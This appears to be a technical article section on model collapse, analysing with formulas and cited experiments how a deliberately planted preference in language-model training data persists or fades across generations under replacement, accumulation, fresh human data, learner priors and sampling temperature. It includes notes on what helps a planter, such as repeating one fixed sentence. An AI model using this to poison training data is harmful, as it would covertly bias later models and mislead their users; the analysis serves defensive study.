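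The expected number of minority words is (1 − α)*k* among those kept and α*k* among those drawn. These add up to *k*, so the expected number again stays constant, and the minority eventually disappears with probability 1 − *k*/*M*, regardless of α. When α is 1, the process is exactly Wright–Fisher.

Replacing less of the corpus slows the process. If a fraction α of the text is replaced in each generation, the variance of the minority's share after one generation is approximately α(2 − α) times its value under full replacement. When α is 0.25, that factor is 0.44, and the average time in Example A rises from about 4,500 generations to about 10,400. The planted view still has a 94% chance of eventually being lost.

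In part (a) of Theorem 1 in Riis's main text, the variance is proportional to α², not α(2 − α) as in the appendix. The main-text version assumes that older text keeps its exact frequencies, so only the new batch adds random error. In the appendix, chance also determines which old words remain. When α is 1/4, drift slows by a factor of 16 in the main-text version but only 2.3 in the appendix version. Both leave the expected share unchanged.

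Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. After 12 generations of full replacement, the Doyle lineage kept 47% of its original vocabulary but only 21% of its distinct three-word sequences. A sequence can disappear even when all its words survive, so a particular phrasing of a planted preference may vanish long before the preference does.

The runs with partial replacement fit the formula less well. The Doyle lineage kept 86% of its vocabulary with a quarter of the text replaced and 84% with half replaced. The formula gives variances in the ratio 0.44 to 0.75 to 1 for a quarter, half and full replacement, so the result for half replacement should have been much closer to that for full replacement. This may be because the runs retained the same passages each time, protecting the words in them.

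The old text in this model comes from the current corpus and may itself be synthetic. Reusing the original human text in every generation is a different intervention, covered in the next section, and it can change where a lineage ends up.

### Growing samples

Drift can also stop before reaching either end state if each generation learns from a larger sample than the last. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) describe recursive training as a random walk in which the sample size determines the length of each step. For an unbiased learner, they find that the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations to keep the accumulated error bounded. In their example of estimating the centre of a bell curve, doubling the sample each generation limits the total variance to twice that of the first estimate.

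Larger samples preserve a planted excess in the same way as they preserve a genuine minority view. If the number of relevant answers starts at 10,000 and doubles in each generation, the standard deviation in Example A stays below about 0.34 points however long the lineage. Most lineages would then stay near 6% indefinitely. With steady growth to 20,000, 30,000 and so on, the share still ends at 0% or 100%, but takes far longer to get there.

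### Which samples count

The *n* in these formulas is the number of answers to the question, not the size of the corpus. As with planting, documents on other topics have no effect. In the billion-document corpus from the first section, 10,000 documents discuss the question, and 600 of these take the planted side in Example A. Using 6% for *p* and a billion for *n* would give an average time of about 450 million generations, which is too high by a factor of 100,000.

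One could instead treat the 600 documents as a share of the whole corpus, about 0.00006%. The number of planted documents in the next generation would then have a standard deviation of about 24.5, compared with 23.7 when only the documents on the topic count. The two calculations give similar estimates of how soon the view might disappear, since that depends on the number of copies. But the view has a 6% chance of taking over the topic and less than a one-in-a-million chance of filling the entire corpus.

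Seddik and colleagues make the point about contexts, the sequences of tokens that come before the one to predict. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different two-token contexts, so even a huge corpus may contain few examples of each. They therefore expect total collapse in any one context to come fairly quickly. To test their conclusions on a neural network, they trained a small GPT-2-style model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and then trained successors on its output. When the successors trained only on synthetic text, their predictions, averaged over 300 contexts, moved further and further from the first generation's. However, the models also showed signs of overfitting, so the result does not show the effect of drift alone.

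The theory treats every context separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. A model may apply what it learns from "Which car should I buy?" to "Can you recommend a car?" For a planted preference, the relevant samples probably include many wordings of the same question, and perhaps related questions too. Researchers would have to measure how far this pooling extends before they could put a realistic *n* into the formulas.

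The number of relevant answers also varies by chance. If a topic has 10,000 documents and each generation samples the whole corpus at random, that number typically changes by about 100, or 1%, per generation. This hardly matters over ten generations, but over several thousand the topic could grow or shrink substantially. The figure of 4,500 generations therefore describes the speed of drift at a constant *n* and is not a forecast for a real lineage.

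### When answers are not independent

The binomial formula treats each answer as a separate draw. Text often violates this assumption, because a writer who has recommended Citroen in one paragraph is likely to do so again in the next. Suppose each document contains *m* answers to the question, with a correlation ρ between answers in the same document. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent answers as

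*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If 10,000 answers come from 1,000 documents with ten answers each, and ρ is 0.5, they carry as much information as about 1,800 independent answers. The average time to loss or takeover in Example A then falls from about 4,500 generations to about 830. If the answers within each document always agree, the effective number of answers equals the number of documents.

Riis notes that the frequencies in one long text may never match the probabilities the generator was meant to convey, because each word depends on the previous ones. For example, a model might choose a side at the start of a conversation and defend it to the end. The transcript could contain thousands of statements for that side and none for the other, even if the model would have chosen differently in another conversation. Riis's theory therefore assumes that each generation publishes a collection of separate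 texts.

Software can introduce dependence too. Programs usually generate their random choices from a starting number called a seed, and reusing a seed can reproduce the same choices. *Break Step* (2026) examines recursive training in which runs that developers intend to be different come out identical. In an extreme case, a developer might ask a model the same question 10,000 times with the same seed and get 10,000 copies of one answer, so the effective *n* would be 1. In Example A, the planted view would then have a 94% chance of disappearing in one generation and a 6% chance of becoming the only answer.

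## Replacing, accumulating and refreshing the training data

When each model generation trains only on the previous generation's output, nothing restores a preference's share of the text once chance or deliberate planting has changed it. But developers usually keep their old text and collect more. Keeping the original human text stops the share from drifting all the way to 0% or 100%, and adding new human text also gives it a level to return to. Both practices protect rare content, but they affect a planted preference very differently.

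### Replace and accumulate compared

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model made a single pass through its data, then generated a new dataset the size of the original. The next model trained on that dataset alone (replace) or together with all the earlier ones (accumulate). Every generation started from new random parameters, so only text passed from one model to the next.

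The original data in this experiment, which stand in for human text, were stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results concern how well a lineage of models preserves whatever its first dataset contained.

The table shows the average error per token on held-out stories, where lower is better. "Size-matched" is a control, explained below.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Fourth, replace, size-matched | Tenth, replace |
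|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| The same, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not run | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run | not run |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run | not run |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run | not run |

For the smallest model, these errors correspond to a perplexity of 6.2 in the first generation. By the fourth, perplexity was 5.7 when data accumulated and 10.9 when it was replaced. By the eighth generation with replacement, the largest model's output contained made-up words such as "possibilitant".

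Accumulating also gives later models more text, so the fourth generation trained on four times as much as the first. To test whether quantity explained the advantage, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained some models on a purely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. These models' error in the fourth generation was 2.18, compared with 2.39 under ordinary replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. Quantity therefore accounts for about a third of the gap, and keeping the earlier data accounts for the rest.

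The low-temperature runs favoured the most likely tokens when sampling, so each synthetic dataset was much less varied than the model that generated it. This severely damaged the models under replace but made almost no difference to the average error under accumulate, even though three of the four datasets in the fourth generation's training set came from such sampling. The undistorted quarter was enough to keep the model's predictions accurate on ordinary stories. The experiment did not measure what happened to rare stories, and the accumulating lineages ran for only about five generations.

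Other kinds of generator gave less uniform results. A diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules became much worse after the first replacement, then changed little over the rest of the eight rounds. With accumulation, its error stayed roughly constant. A variational autoencoder trained on photographs of celebrities kept getting worse even with accumulation, though far more slowly than with replacement. Its faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so accumulation had preserved its ability to represent a rare feature but not how often it generated that feature.

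### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model estimates the weights from *T* real examples, whose values include random noise of variance σ². It then produces *T* synthetic examples with new noise for the next model, and so on. The first model's expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). By generation *n*, that error has grown by a factor of

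- *n* under replace,
- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* under size-matched replacement,
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² under accumulate.

After ten generations, the factors are 10, 2.93 and 1.55. The first two grow without limit, but the third never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The third is bounded because the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the accumulated data when it arrives, so its noise moves the estimate 1/*i* as far as it would alone and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error.

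In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the bound to a wide family of statistical models, assuming large samples and estimators with no systematic error. The family includes the binomial distribution, which describes how an answer's share varies between batches. Suppose nobody plants anything in Example A, each batch contains 10,000 answers, and the minority share starts at 2%. The share in a single batch then has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. If the data accumulate, the standard deviation across lineages never exceeds 0.18 points. If each batch instead replaces the previous one, 98% of lineages would eventually lose the minority view.

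This works even when the original human text becomes a small part of the data. By generation 100, it makes up 1% of the total. It has its effect early, by setting the average that all later batches reproduce.

### A floor that more data do not remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that appears to contradict this. They found that even 1% of synthetic data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows. They also used linear regression, with a share *p*₂ of the examples coming from a source that differs from the real one. With *n* examples in total, the error is approximately

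σ²*d*/*n* + *p*₂²*c*²,

where *c*² measures how far the synthetic source is from the real one. Collecting more data of both kinds shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves the second unchanged. The second term can be very small, however. With 1% synthetic data, it is one ten-thousandth of *c*². The result is "strong" because the floor exists at any fixed synthetic share, and not because the damage is necessarily large.

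The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the synthetic source. In the accumulation model, synthetic examples are wrong only because earlier models learned from finite samples, so starting with more real examples would reduce the error in every generation. Dohmatob and colleagues instead hold the mismatch between synthetic and real data fixed.

They also trained new language models on mixtures of an existing story collection and stories that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model wrote from the same prompts. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional training data. The researchers expected an eventual plateau but did not observe one in these mixtures. In a separate test using only synthetic text, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond 30 billion.

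Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that models will degrade badly unless synthetic data almost disappear from training. They point out that in the accumulation results, the human share of the data can fall towards zero without the error growing indefinitely. They add that training sets keep growing, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama models to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They do expect models to lose rare content, but in 2025 they knew of no work connecting that loss to how developers carry data forward from one model generation to the next.

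The fixed mismatch describes a planted preference better. If half of the answers in a training set come from a model with an excess of four points and half from people, a model that copies frequencies has an excess of two points, however large the set is. The squared error is then a quarter of what it would be with slanted text alone, as the formula gives for *p*₂ = 1/2.

### Fixed budgets and weighted data

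Accumulation makes every training run larger than the last, which no developer can sustain indefinitely. The variant by Kazdan and colleagues avoids this by training each model on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the test error in these experiments appeared to stabilise, but that nobody had proved it must.

If a model copies the frequencies in its training data, subsampling adds chance error at each generation without favouring any answer. A rare answer, including a planted one, may be missing from one generation's subset, but it remains in the full collection and can reappear in a later subset.

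Some developers cannot keep old data at all, for example because privacy law limits how long they may store it. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, analysed a lineage in which each generation receives *n* new human samples and *m* samples from the previous model. The developer gives the human batch a total weight *w* and the synthetic batch 1 − *w*. If *k* is the ratio *n*/*m*, the weight that minimises long-run error is

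*w* = [√(*k*² + 4*k*) − *k*]/2.

With equal batches, this is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error is then 61.8% of what it would be with the new human batch alone. Synthetic text helps because it carries information from earlier human batches that the developer no longer has.

It also carries over a planted excess. At a human weight of 0.618, each generation keeps 38.2% of the previous excess, so an excess of four points falls to about 1.5 after one generation and 0.6 after two. Weighting matters more when human text is scarce. If there are 100 synthetic samples for each human one, simply pooling them gives the human batch a weight of about 0.01, and the excess is still 3.6 points after ten generations. The optimal weight is 0.095, which reduces the excess to about 1.5 points in that time and cuts the long-run error to about a fifth of its value under pooling.

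To apply these weights, the developer has to know which samples humans wrote. For this, He and colleagues suggest watermarks and statistical detectors. Their formula for the optimal weights also assumes that the previous model's errors were due only to chance. A developer who suspected a planted preference would therefore have reason to give the human text more weight than the formula does.

### How much fresh human text is enough

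Gilestro calculated how much diversity survives if *m* human samples join *n* samples from the previous model at every generation. Diversity here means the probability that two randomly chosen samples differ. It settles at the following fraction of the diversity in human text:

*m*(2*n* + *m* − 1) / (*n* + 2*nm* + *m*²).

When *m* is much smaller than *n*, this is close to 2*m*/(2*m* + 1), which does not depend on *n*. One human sample per generation preserves about two-thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve about 95%. A larger synthetic sample dilutes the human text but slows drift in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. Conservation biologists use the same result when they recommend one migrant per generation to keep a small population genetically diverse.

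Preserving a particular rare answer takes more human data. An answer with a share *p* appears at least once among *m* human samples with probability 1 − e^(−*mp*). For the 2% view in Example A, 50 human answers give a 63% chance of including it, and 250 give a 99% chance. For an item that occurs once in 10,000 samples, even 10,000 human samples per generation give only a 63% chance.

The samples also have to cover the right subject. In one simulation, Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of distributing the same amount of human data. Concentrating it on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it evenly across the topics preserved 7%.

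Trained networks needed somewhat more real data than the exact model. An image autoencoder trained only on its own output went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. It kept all thirty when about 10% of its training data was real, whereas the exact model needed about 5%. Gilestro attributes the difference to the autoencoder's tendency to favour its most common outputs.

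Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, combined fresh data with accumulation. Each round adds new human and synthetic samples to everything collected so far, and the next model trains on the whole collection. Let α be the human share of each round's new data, and suppose a model trained on *n* purely human samples has an error proportional to *n*^(−*r*), where *r* describes how quickly it learns. Under fairly general conditions, the distance between the model and the human distribution after *t* rounds then shrinks at least as fast as the slower of *t*^(−*r*) and *t*^(−α), with an extra logarithmic factor if the two are equal.

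The models thus converge on human text for any α above zero, but perhaps very slowly. If the error shrinks as *t*^(−α), halving it takes multiplying the number of rounds by about a thousand at α = 0.1 and by four at α = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on text from WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles than WikiText-2. The variety of the model's phrases fell nearly to zero when the rounds included no human text, but with 10% human text it held up and perplexity on real articles kept improving. However, each round continued from the previous model's parameters and trained only on the new mixture, so text from earlier rounds affected later models only through those parameters. The experiment supports the claim that a little human data helps more directly than it tests the predicted rate.

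### What happens to an excess of four points

None of these papers tracks a planted preference, so the figures below are new calculations. They assume that every model exactly copies the frequencies in its training data, and that the batches are equal in size and large enough that chance has a negligible effect. A slanted model with an excess of four percentage points writes the first synthetic batch. The table gives the excess in each of its successors, in the same units.

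| Training data | 1st successor | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Latest output and an equal fresh human batch | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0 |
| One original human batch and all synthetic batches | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with a fresh human batch each round | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

If each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, the excess stays at four points on average, although drift would move individual lineages up or down. If a share α of each training set is new human text and the rest is the previous generation's output, the excess shrinks by a factor of 1 − α each generation, because the human text adds no excess. When half of the training set is new human text, for example, the excess halves every generation.

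With accumulation but no fresh data, the excess instead halves once and then stays constant. The first successor trains on one human batch with no excess and one slanted batch with an excess of four points, which gives it an excess of two. Its output has the same excess, so adding that output to the collection leaves the average at two points, and the same is true for every later model. The minority view stays at 4% indefinitely in Example A, and the planted brand stays at 12% in Example B.

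The size of the later batches does not affect this result. The lasting excess depends only on how much of the collection the first slanted batch made up when it arrived. A shift planted in the *i*-th batch leaves a permanent excess of 1/*i* of its original size. If nine human batches were already there, the excess would be 0.4 points and still permanent. The π²/6 bound does not prevent this, because it limits the total effect of random errors without reversing any of them.

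If a fresh human batch is also added each round, the first successor trains on two human batches and one slanted batch, for an excess of 4/3, or 1.33. The second successor's training set adds another human batch and the first successor's output, which has an excess of 1.33, so the average over five batches is (4 + 1.33)/5, or 1.07. From then on, the excess in successor *t* + 1 is (2*t* + 2)/(2*t* + 3) times the excess in successor *t*. This ratio approaches one as *t* grows, so the decline slows. The excess eventually becomes proportional to 1/√*t*, the rate that Wang and colleagues derived for α = 1/2. It is 0.81 points in the fourth successor and takes until about the eighteenth to halve.

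Accumulation with fresh data starts with a lower excess than replacement because the original human batch stays in the training data. From the second successor on, its excess is higher than under replacement, since the original slanted batch also remains.

Accumulating data therefore protects a planted preference as well as rare human content. An accumulated collection keeps both the 200 minority answers that people wrote and the extra ones that a slanted model wrote, and a model that copies frequencies treats them alike. Accumulation was the remedy for lost content in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, but it also makes a planted excess last longer than under any other regime except pure replacement, where drift eventually determines the outcome.

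As Gilestro showed, preserving diversity depends on the number of human samples, but eroding a planted excess depends on their fraction. Suppose that in Example B, each generation learns from 10,000 recommendations by the previous model and ten by people. In the long run, those ten would preserve 95% of the diversity in human recommendations. But they make up only 0.1% of the training set, so the planted excess shrinks by 0.1% per generation and takes about 690 generations to halve. A developer could therefore add enough human text to prevent collapse while barely reducing the planted excess.

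With ten human samples, a brand's share would also vary widely by chance across lineages. Its long-run average would be the human level of 10%, but its standard deviation would be about 6.5 points, more than the planted excess. High overall diversity does not guarantee that any particular answer is close to its human share.

To preserve minority answers and erode a planted preference quickly, the developer needs enough fresh human answers to include the minority ones, and these human answers must make up a large part of the training data on that question. A mixture that is half human overall may be far from half human on one question. If the data contains nine model answers about which car to buy for every human answer, the human fraction on that question is 10%, and the excess takes nearly seven generations to halve under replacement.

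### Planting documents in the human pool

The calculations assume that the human text contains no planted documents. But someone who plants a preference by publishing documents adds them to the human text. In Example A, the planter adds 426 documents to 10,000 genuine ones on the question. A developer who saves that collection as the original human data also saves the planted documents.

The reference level is then 6% instead of 2%. Accumulation holds the lineage at 6%, so the whole four-point excess survives instead of half. Mixing the saved collection into every training set no longer helps, because both halves of the mixture have the same excess. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the supposedly real data keep coming from a biased source, the models converge on that source at the same rates as they would otherwise converge on the true distribution.

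Clean new data can still reduce the excess. Suppose the original batch contains the planted documents and no later human batch does. With accumulation, the excess in the first four successors is 2.67, 2.13, 1.83 and 1.63 points, exactly twice the values in the table. It still declines in proportion to 1/√*t*.

New crawls are not necessarily clean, though, because a crawler that returns a year later finds many of the same pages, including the planter's. The influence of the planted documents depends on how quickly they shrink as a fraction of human writing on the question. If this fraction falls in proportion to *t*^(−*q*), the guarantee by Wang and colleagues includes a third rate, and the slowest of the three applies. They tested this with simulated data in which a spurious group of values made up a gradually falling fraction of the real samples. When the fraction fell slowly, so did the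 models' error. This experiment is their closest to a plant, although the data were numbers and not text.

Text collected before the preference was planted avoids the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading developers already hold large amounts of text from before synthetic writing became common. Making such text half of every training set would halve the excess at each generation, just as new human text does. It would not help with a product or dispute newer than the text.

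A developer can also lose this protection by changing the standard for later data. In Gilestro's simulations, a lineage that adopted its own collapsed output as the standard never recovered what it had lost. A developer would make the corresponding mistake with a planted preference by labelling a slanted model's answers as verified human data. Those answers would then keep supplying the excess that the human text was supposed to dilute.

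### Text from other developers' models

The calculations so far assume that one lineage writes all the synthetic text, but on the web a slanted model's output mixes with that of many others. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% of crawlable pages includes pages that people wrote and models only edited, so the proportion of fully generated text is lower. A share of pages also differs from a share of words produced. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which implied that ChatGPT wrote about a thousandth of humanity's daily words.

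Suppose a developer trains each generation on a new crawl in which 24% of the answers to a question come from models. If the slanted lineage wrote all of those answers, an excess of four points would fall to 0.96 in the next generation and 0.23 in the one after. If it wrote only a quarter of them and the other models were at the human level, the excess would fall to 0.24 points in the next generation.

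Dilution also spreads the preference, because other developers train on the same web. Suppose a collection is half human-written and half model-written, and the slanted lineage produced a quarter of the model-written half. Every developer whose model copies the collection's frequencies gets an excess of 0.5 points. If the collection then accumulates without fresh human data, all of their models keep that excess. With four equally productive developers, the preference is a quarter as strong as it would be in a single lineage, but it appears in four times as many models.

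Other models may not give the planted answer at the human level, either. Toyota made up 94% of the answers in Parikh's census, which suggests that many models have strong preferences of their own. Their text could reduce the planted answer's share below its human level, or reinforce it if they favour the same answer.

The web may matter less than the text that developers have models write for the later stages of training. In the cases that Gilestro cites, models wrote about 98% of the data for those stages. If the slanted lineage's latest model wrote that share of the answers to a question in each generation, and people wrote the rest, 3.3 of the original four points would remain after ten generations. If the developer used a different company's model instead, the planted excess could disappear from that stage in one generation, and any preference the other model had would replace it.

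## Systematic distortion by the learner and by the way text is sampled

Drift leaves a planted share unchanged on average, and fresh human text pulls it towards the human level. The share can also shift systematically if the network learns some answers more readily than others from the same evidence, or if the software that samples its text favours answers that are already common.

### Iterated learning

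Cognitive scientists studied distortion by the learner long before language models existed. They used iterated learning, in which each member of a chain learns from data the previous member produced, then produces data for the next. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) trace the method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who used it in 1932 to expose people's hidden biases.

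The standard theory assumes Bayesian learners. Each starts with the same prior, which assigns a probability P₀(*h*) to every hypothesis *h* about how the data arise. After seeing data *d*, the learner updates these to posterior probabilities:

P(*h* | *d*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) P₀(*h*).

The learner then draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and uses it to generate data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that, over many generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies this result to language models. The paper also cites an experiment in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from their predecessors' answers. The answers settled on a rising straight line within four generations, regardless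 of the starting relationship.

The proof uses the fact that the chain alternates between two random draws, a hypothesis given the data and data given the hypothesis. Chazelle and Wang identify this as a Gibbs sampler, a standard method of drawing from a joint distribution. If one generation's hypotheses follow the prior, its data occur with overall probability P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *h*) P₀(*h*), summed over the hypotheses. The next generation holds hypothesis *h* with probability Σ P(*h* | *d*) P(*d*), summed over the data, which equals P₀(*h*), so the distribution stays the same. If every hypothesis can produce every dataset, the prior is the only distribution that stays the same, and the chain approaches it from any starting point.

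In the case of a planted preference, the hypothesis is the share of the planted answer. Suppose the prior has mean μ and counts for as much as *s* observed answers (formally, it is a beta distribution). A learner that sees *n* answers, a share *p* of them planted, then adopts on average the share

(*np* + *s*μ) / (*n* + *s*).

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *s* fresh answers in every generation, except that the planted answer appears among them at the rate μ instead of the human rate. Each generation multiplies the gap between the planted share and μ by *n*/(*n* + *s*).

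### Agreement and conflict with the learner's leanings

Whether this force makes a planted preference grow or fade depends on whether the preference is above or below μ. The table applies the formula to Example B, with 1,000 answers per generation and a prior equivalent to 100 answers. The table's figures and the worked figures for both examples in the rest of this section are new calculations.

| Share of the brand | Start | After ten generations, prior mean 5% | After ten generations, prior mean 25% |
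|---|---|---|---|
| Planted lineage | 14% | 8.5% | 20.8% |
| Lineage without planting | 10% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Difference | 4 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

A prior that favours the brand raises its share well above the planted level, but the brand would have reached 19.2% without any planting. The effect of the planting fades at the same rate in both columns. When the prior agrees with the planted preference, this fading is hard to detect and can look like amplification, because the prior keeps raising the share.

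The effect of planting fades more slowly when each generation has more data. With the same prior, it takes about 70 generations to halve at 10,000 answers per generation, but only one generation at 100 answers.

The fate of a planted preference also depends on where it was planted. In many experiments, every generation is fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. If the preference was planted only in the fine-tuning text, the shared starting model pulls later generations back toward its original preferences. If it was planted in the starting model's pretraining data, it is part of the prior, and the starting model restores it whenever chance or other text reduces it.

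*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* shows that a model can prefer correct solutions for reasons other than how often they appear in its training data. A brand has no comparable advantage, so any preference a model has among brands more plausibly comes from its earlier training.

### Tests on language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues extended the theory to language models in 2024, but their learners adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. The chain then ends on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If the prior gives one view 51% and its rival 49%, learners that draw at random would hold the first view 51% of the time in the long run, while learners that adopt the most probable view would all hold it once they reached the higher peak.

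The theorem also allows the chain to stop at a lower peak. The starting data can then have a permanent effect, since a planted preference might move a lineage from one peak to another. The plant's effect therefore need not fade when learners maximise, as it always does when they draw at random.

Ren and colleagues first tested the theory without changing any model's parameters. In each generation, a model was given a few examples of which objects turn on a light, and it generated a rule and new examples for the next generation. Each of the five objects could have one of three roles, so there were 243 possible rules. Uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero over the generations, faster at low sampling temperatures.

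To create a bias deliberately, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made models more likely to assign the screen the role "off", although its true role was undetermined. They tested six strengths of this bias, and five of the six lineages converged on "off" when the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule. Stronger evidence made convergence harder. Every generation received the misleading instruction, so this is closer to planting a preference in the shared starting model than to planting it once in the text.

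In another test, models invented acronyms and learned from the 20 that the previous generation had written. Language models tend to favour common words, and the researchers varied how many of the first 20 acronyms were common words. The final share of common words was between 93% and 98% when the first 20 included four, six, eight or ten, and 44% when they included two. This tendency therefore increased the share from every starting point, but not to the same level in the time available. In a third experiment, which did update the parameters of Llama-2-7B, the model's responses grew longer over successive rounds. However, another model ranked the responses, so selection contributed to the change.

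Guo and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations. Each generation started from the same base model and trained on 50,000 passages that its predecessor had written. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

Some of the changes look like the effect of a prior that favours regular forms. In English, irregular verb forms declined by 42.7% over ten generations. "Wringed" replaced the rare form "wrung" by the third generation, while the common form "went" survived to the tenth. The theory predicts this, because many examples of a form outweigh the prior. Sentence constructions followed a similar pattern, with the rarest quarter keeping 32% of its original diversity and the most common quarter keeping 88%. A planted answer that conflicts with a model's prior would likewise last longer if the question comes up often.

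The best evidence that a lineage forgets its starting point comes from a measure of how closely similar meanings go with similar sentence structures. Lineages that started from ordinary text scored 0.41 at first, 0.47 at the third generation, and 0.31 after ten generations. Lineages that started from artificially regular text scored 0.52, 0.54 and 0.33 at the same points, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. Both scores rose before they fell, so the early direction of a change can be misleading. The theorem by Ren and colleagues predicts steady amplification and does not account for the reversal.

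Guo and colleagues describe the match between fine-tuning and Bayesian learning as an empirical correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. They also fitted a curve in which word frequency falls as a power of rank, and their interpretation of a drop in the exponent from 1.07 to 0.82 as a narrowing of the vocabulary is questionable. A lower exponent ordinarily means that frequency falls less steeply, which leaves rare words a larger share of the text.

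Even a slight bias in the learner can have large effects over a long chain of generations. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which ten small neural networks in each of 300 generations learned invented quantifiers (quantifiers are words such as "most" or "some"). One class of quantifiers was slightly easier for individual networks to learn. The chains started from random quantifiers but came to use that class.

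### Temperature and the rank of the planted answer

The second distortion comes from the sampling software. A language model computes a score *z* for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1, the software draws from the probabilities that the model learned. At lower temperatures, it raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/*T*, which increases the advantage of the more likely token.

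If each generation trains only on the previous one's output and copies its frequencies, this distortion compounds. Sampling at *T* = 0.8 raises the odds to the power 1.25 in every generation. In Example A, the planted view starts with odds of 0.06/0.94, or 0.064, which fall to 0.032 after one generation and 0.014 after two. In Example B, the planted brand starts with odds of 1.47 against each of its nine rivals, and these odds grow.

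| Generations at *T* = 0.8 | Planted view in Example A | Planted brand in Example B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 14% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 26% |
| 10 | close to 0% | 80% |

Ten generations at *T* = 0.8 have the same effect as sampling once from the first model at a temperature of about 0.11. In Example A, the planted preference's share falls below the human level of 2% by the second generation. Even without planting, the human minority view would disappear, falling from 2% to 0.8% and then 0.2%. In Example B, an unplanted lineage would stay in its ten-way tie, so the planting alone determines which brand takes over. The same four-point excess vanishes in Example A and grows to 70 points in Example B because sharpening favors higher-ranked options, regardless of their excess over human text.

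The leading answer always gains share and the least common one always loses it, but an answer in between can rise and then fall. Suppose one rival in Example B had 15%, the planted brand 14% and the other eight brands 8.9% each. The planted brand would rise to 34% by the ninth generation as the eight smaller brands shrank, then fall to about 0.25% by the twentieth as the leader took over. An experiment that stopped after nine generations would show strong amplification of the planted preference and miss its later near-disappearance.

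Sharpening also raises the amount of fresh human text needed to erode a planted preference. Under exact copying, any amount of fresh human text reduces the excess in each generation. With sharpening, if a share α of each training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, a small excess in a ten-way tie changes by a factor of (1 − α)/*T* per generation. It shrinks only if α is greater than 1 − *T*, which is 20% at *T* = 0.8. The larger excess in Example B raises this threshold slightly, to about 23%. With only 10% human text, the planted brand still reaches 35% after ten generations and eventually levels off near 86%. With 50%, the excess falls to about 1.1 points after three generations.

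In Example A, making half of the training data fresh human text keeps the minority view from disappearing but does not restore it to its share in human text. Its share settles at about 1.2%, whether or not someone planted the view, because sharpening removes part of it in every generation.

### Answers longer than one token

Temperature acts on individual tokens, so these figures are exact only for single-token answers. For longer answers, the outcome depends on where the wordings diverge. If every reply starts with "I would buy a" and continues with a one-token brand name, the calculation holds at that token. If the first word commits the reply to one side, the most common opening gains share, and that opening may not belong to the most common side.

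Suppose the majority replies in Example A open in 47 different ways, each accounting for 2% of all replies, while the planted view always opens the same way and accounts for 6%. The planted opening is three times as common as any other, so at *T* = 0.8 the planted view rises from 6% to 38% of replies after five generations. A planter could therefore benefit from repeating one fixed sentence, at least when the majority's wording varies. The example assumes that each opening starts with a different token and that the model does not recombine them.

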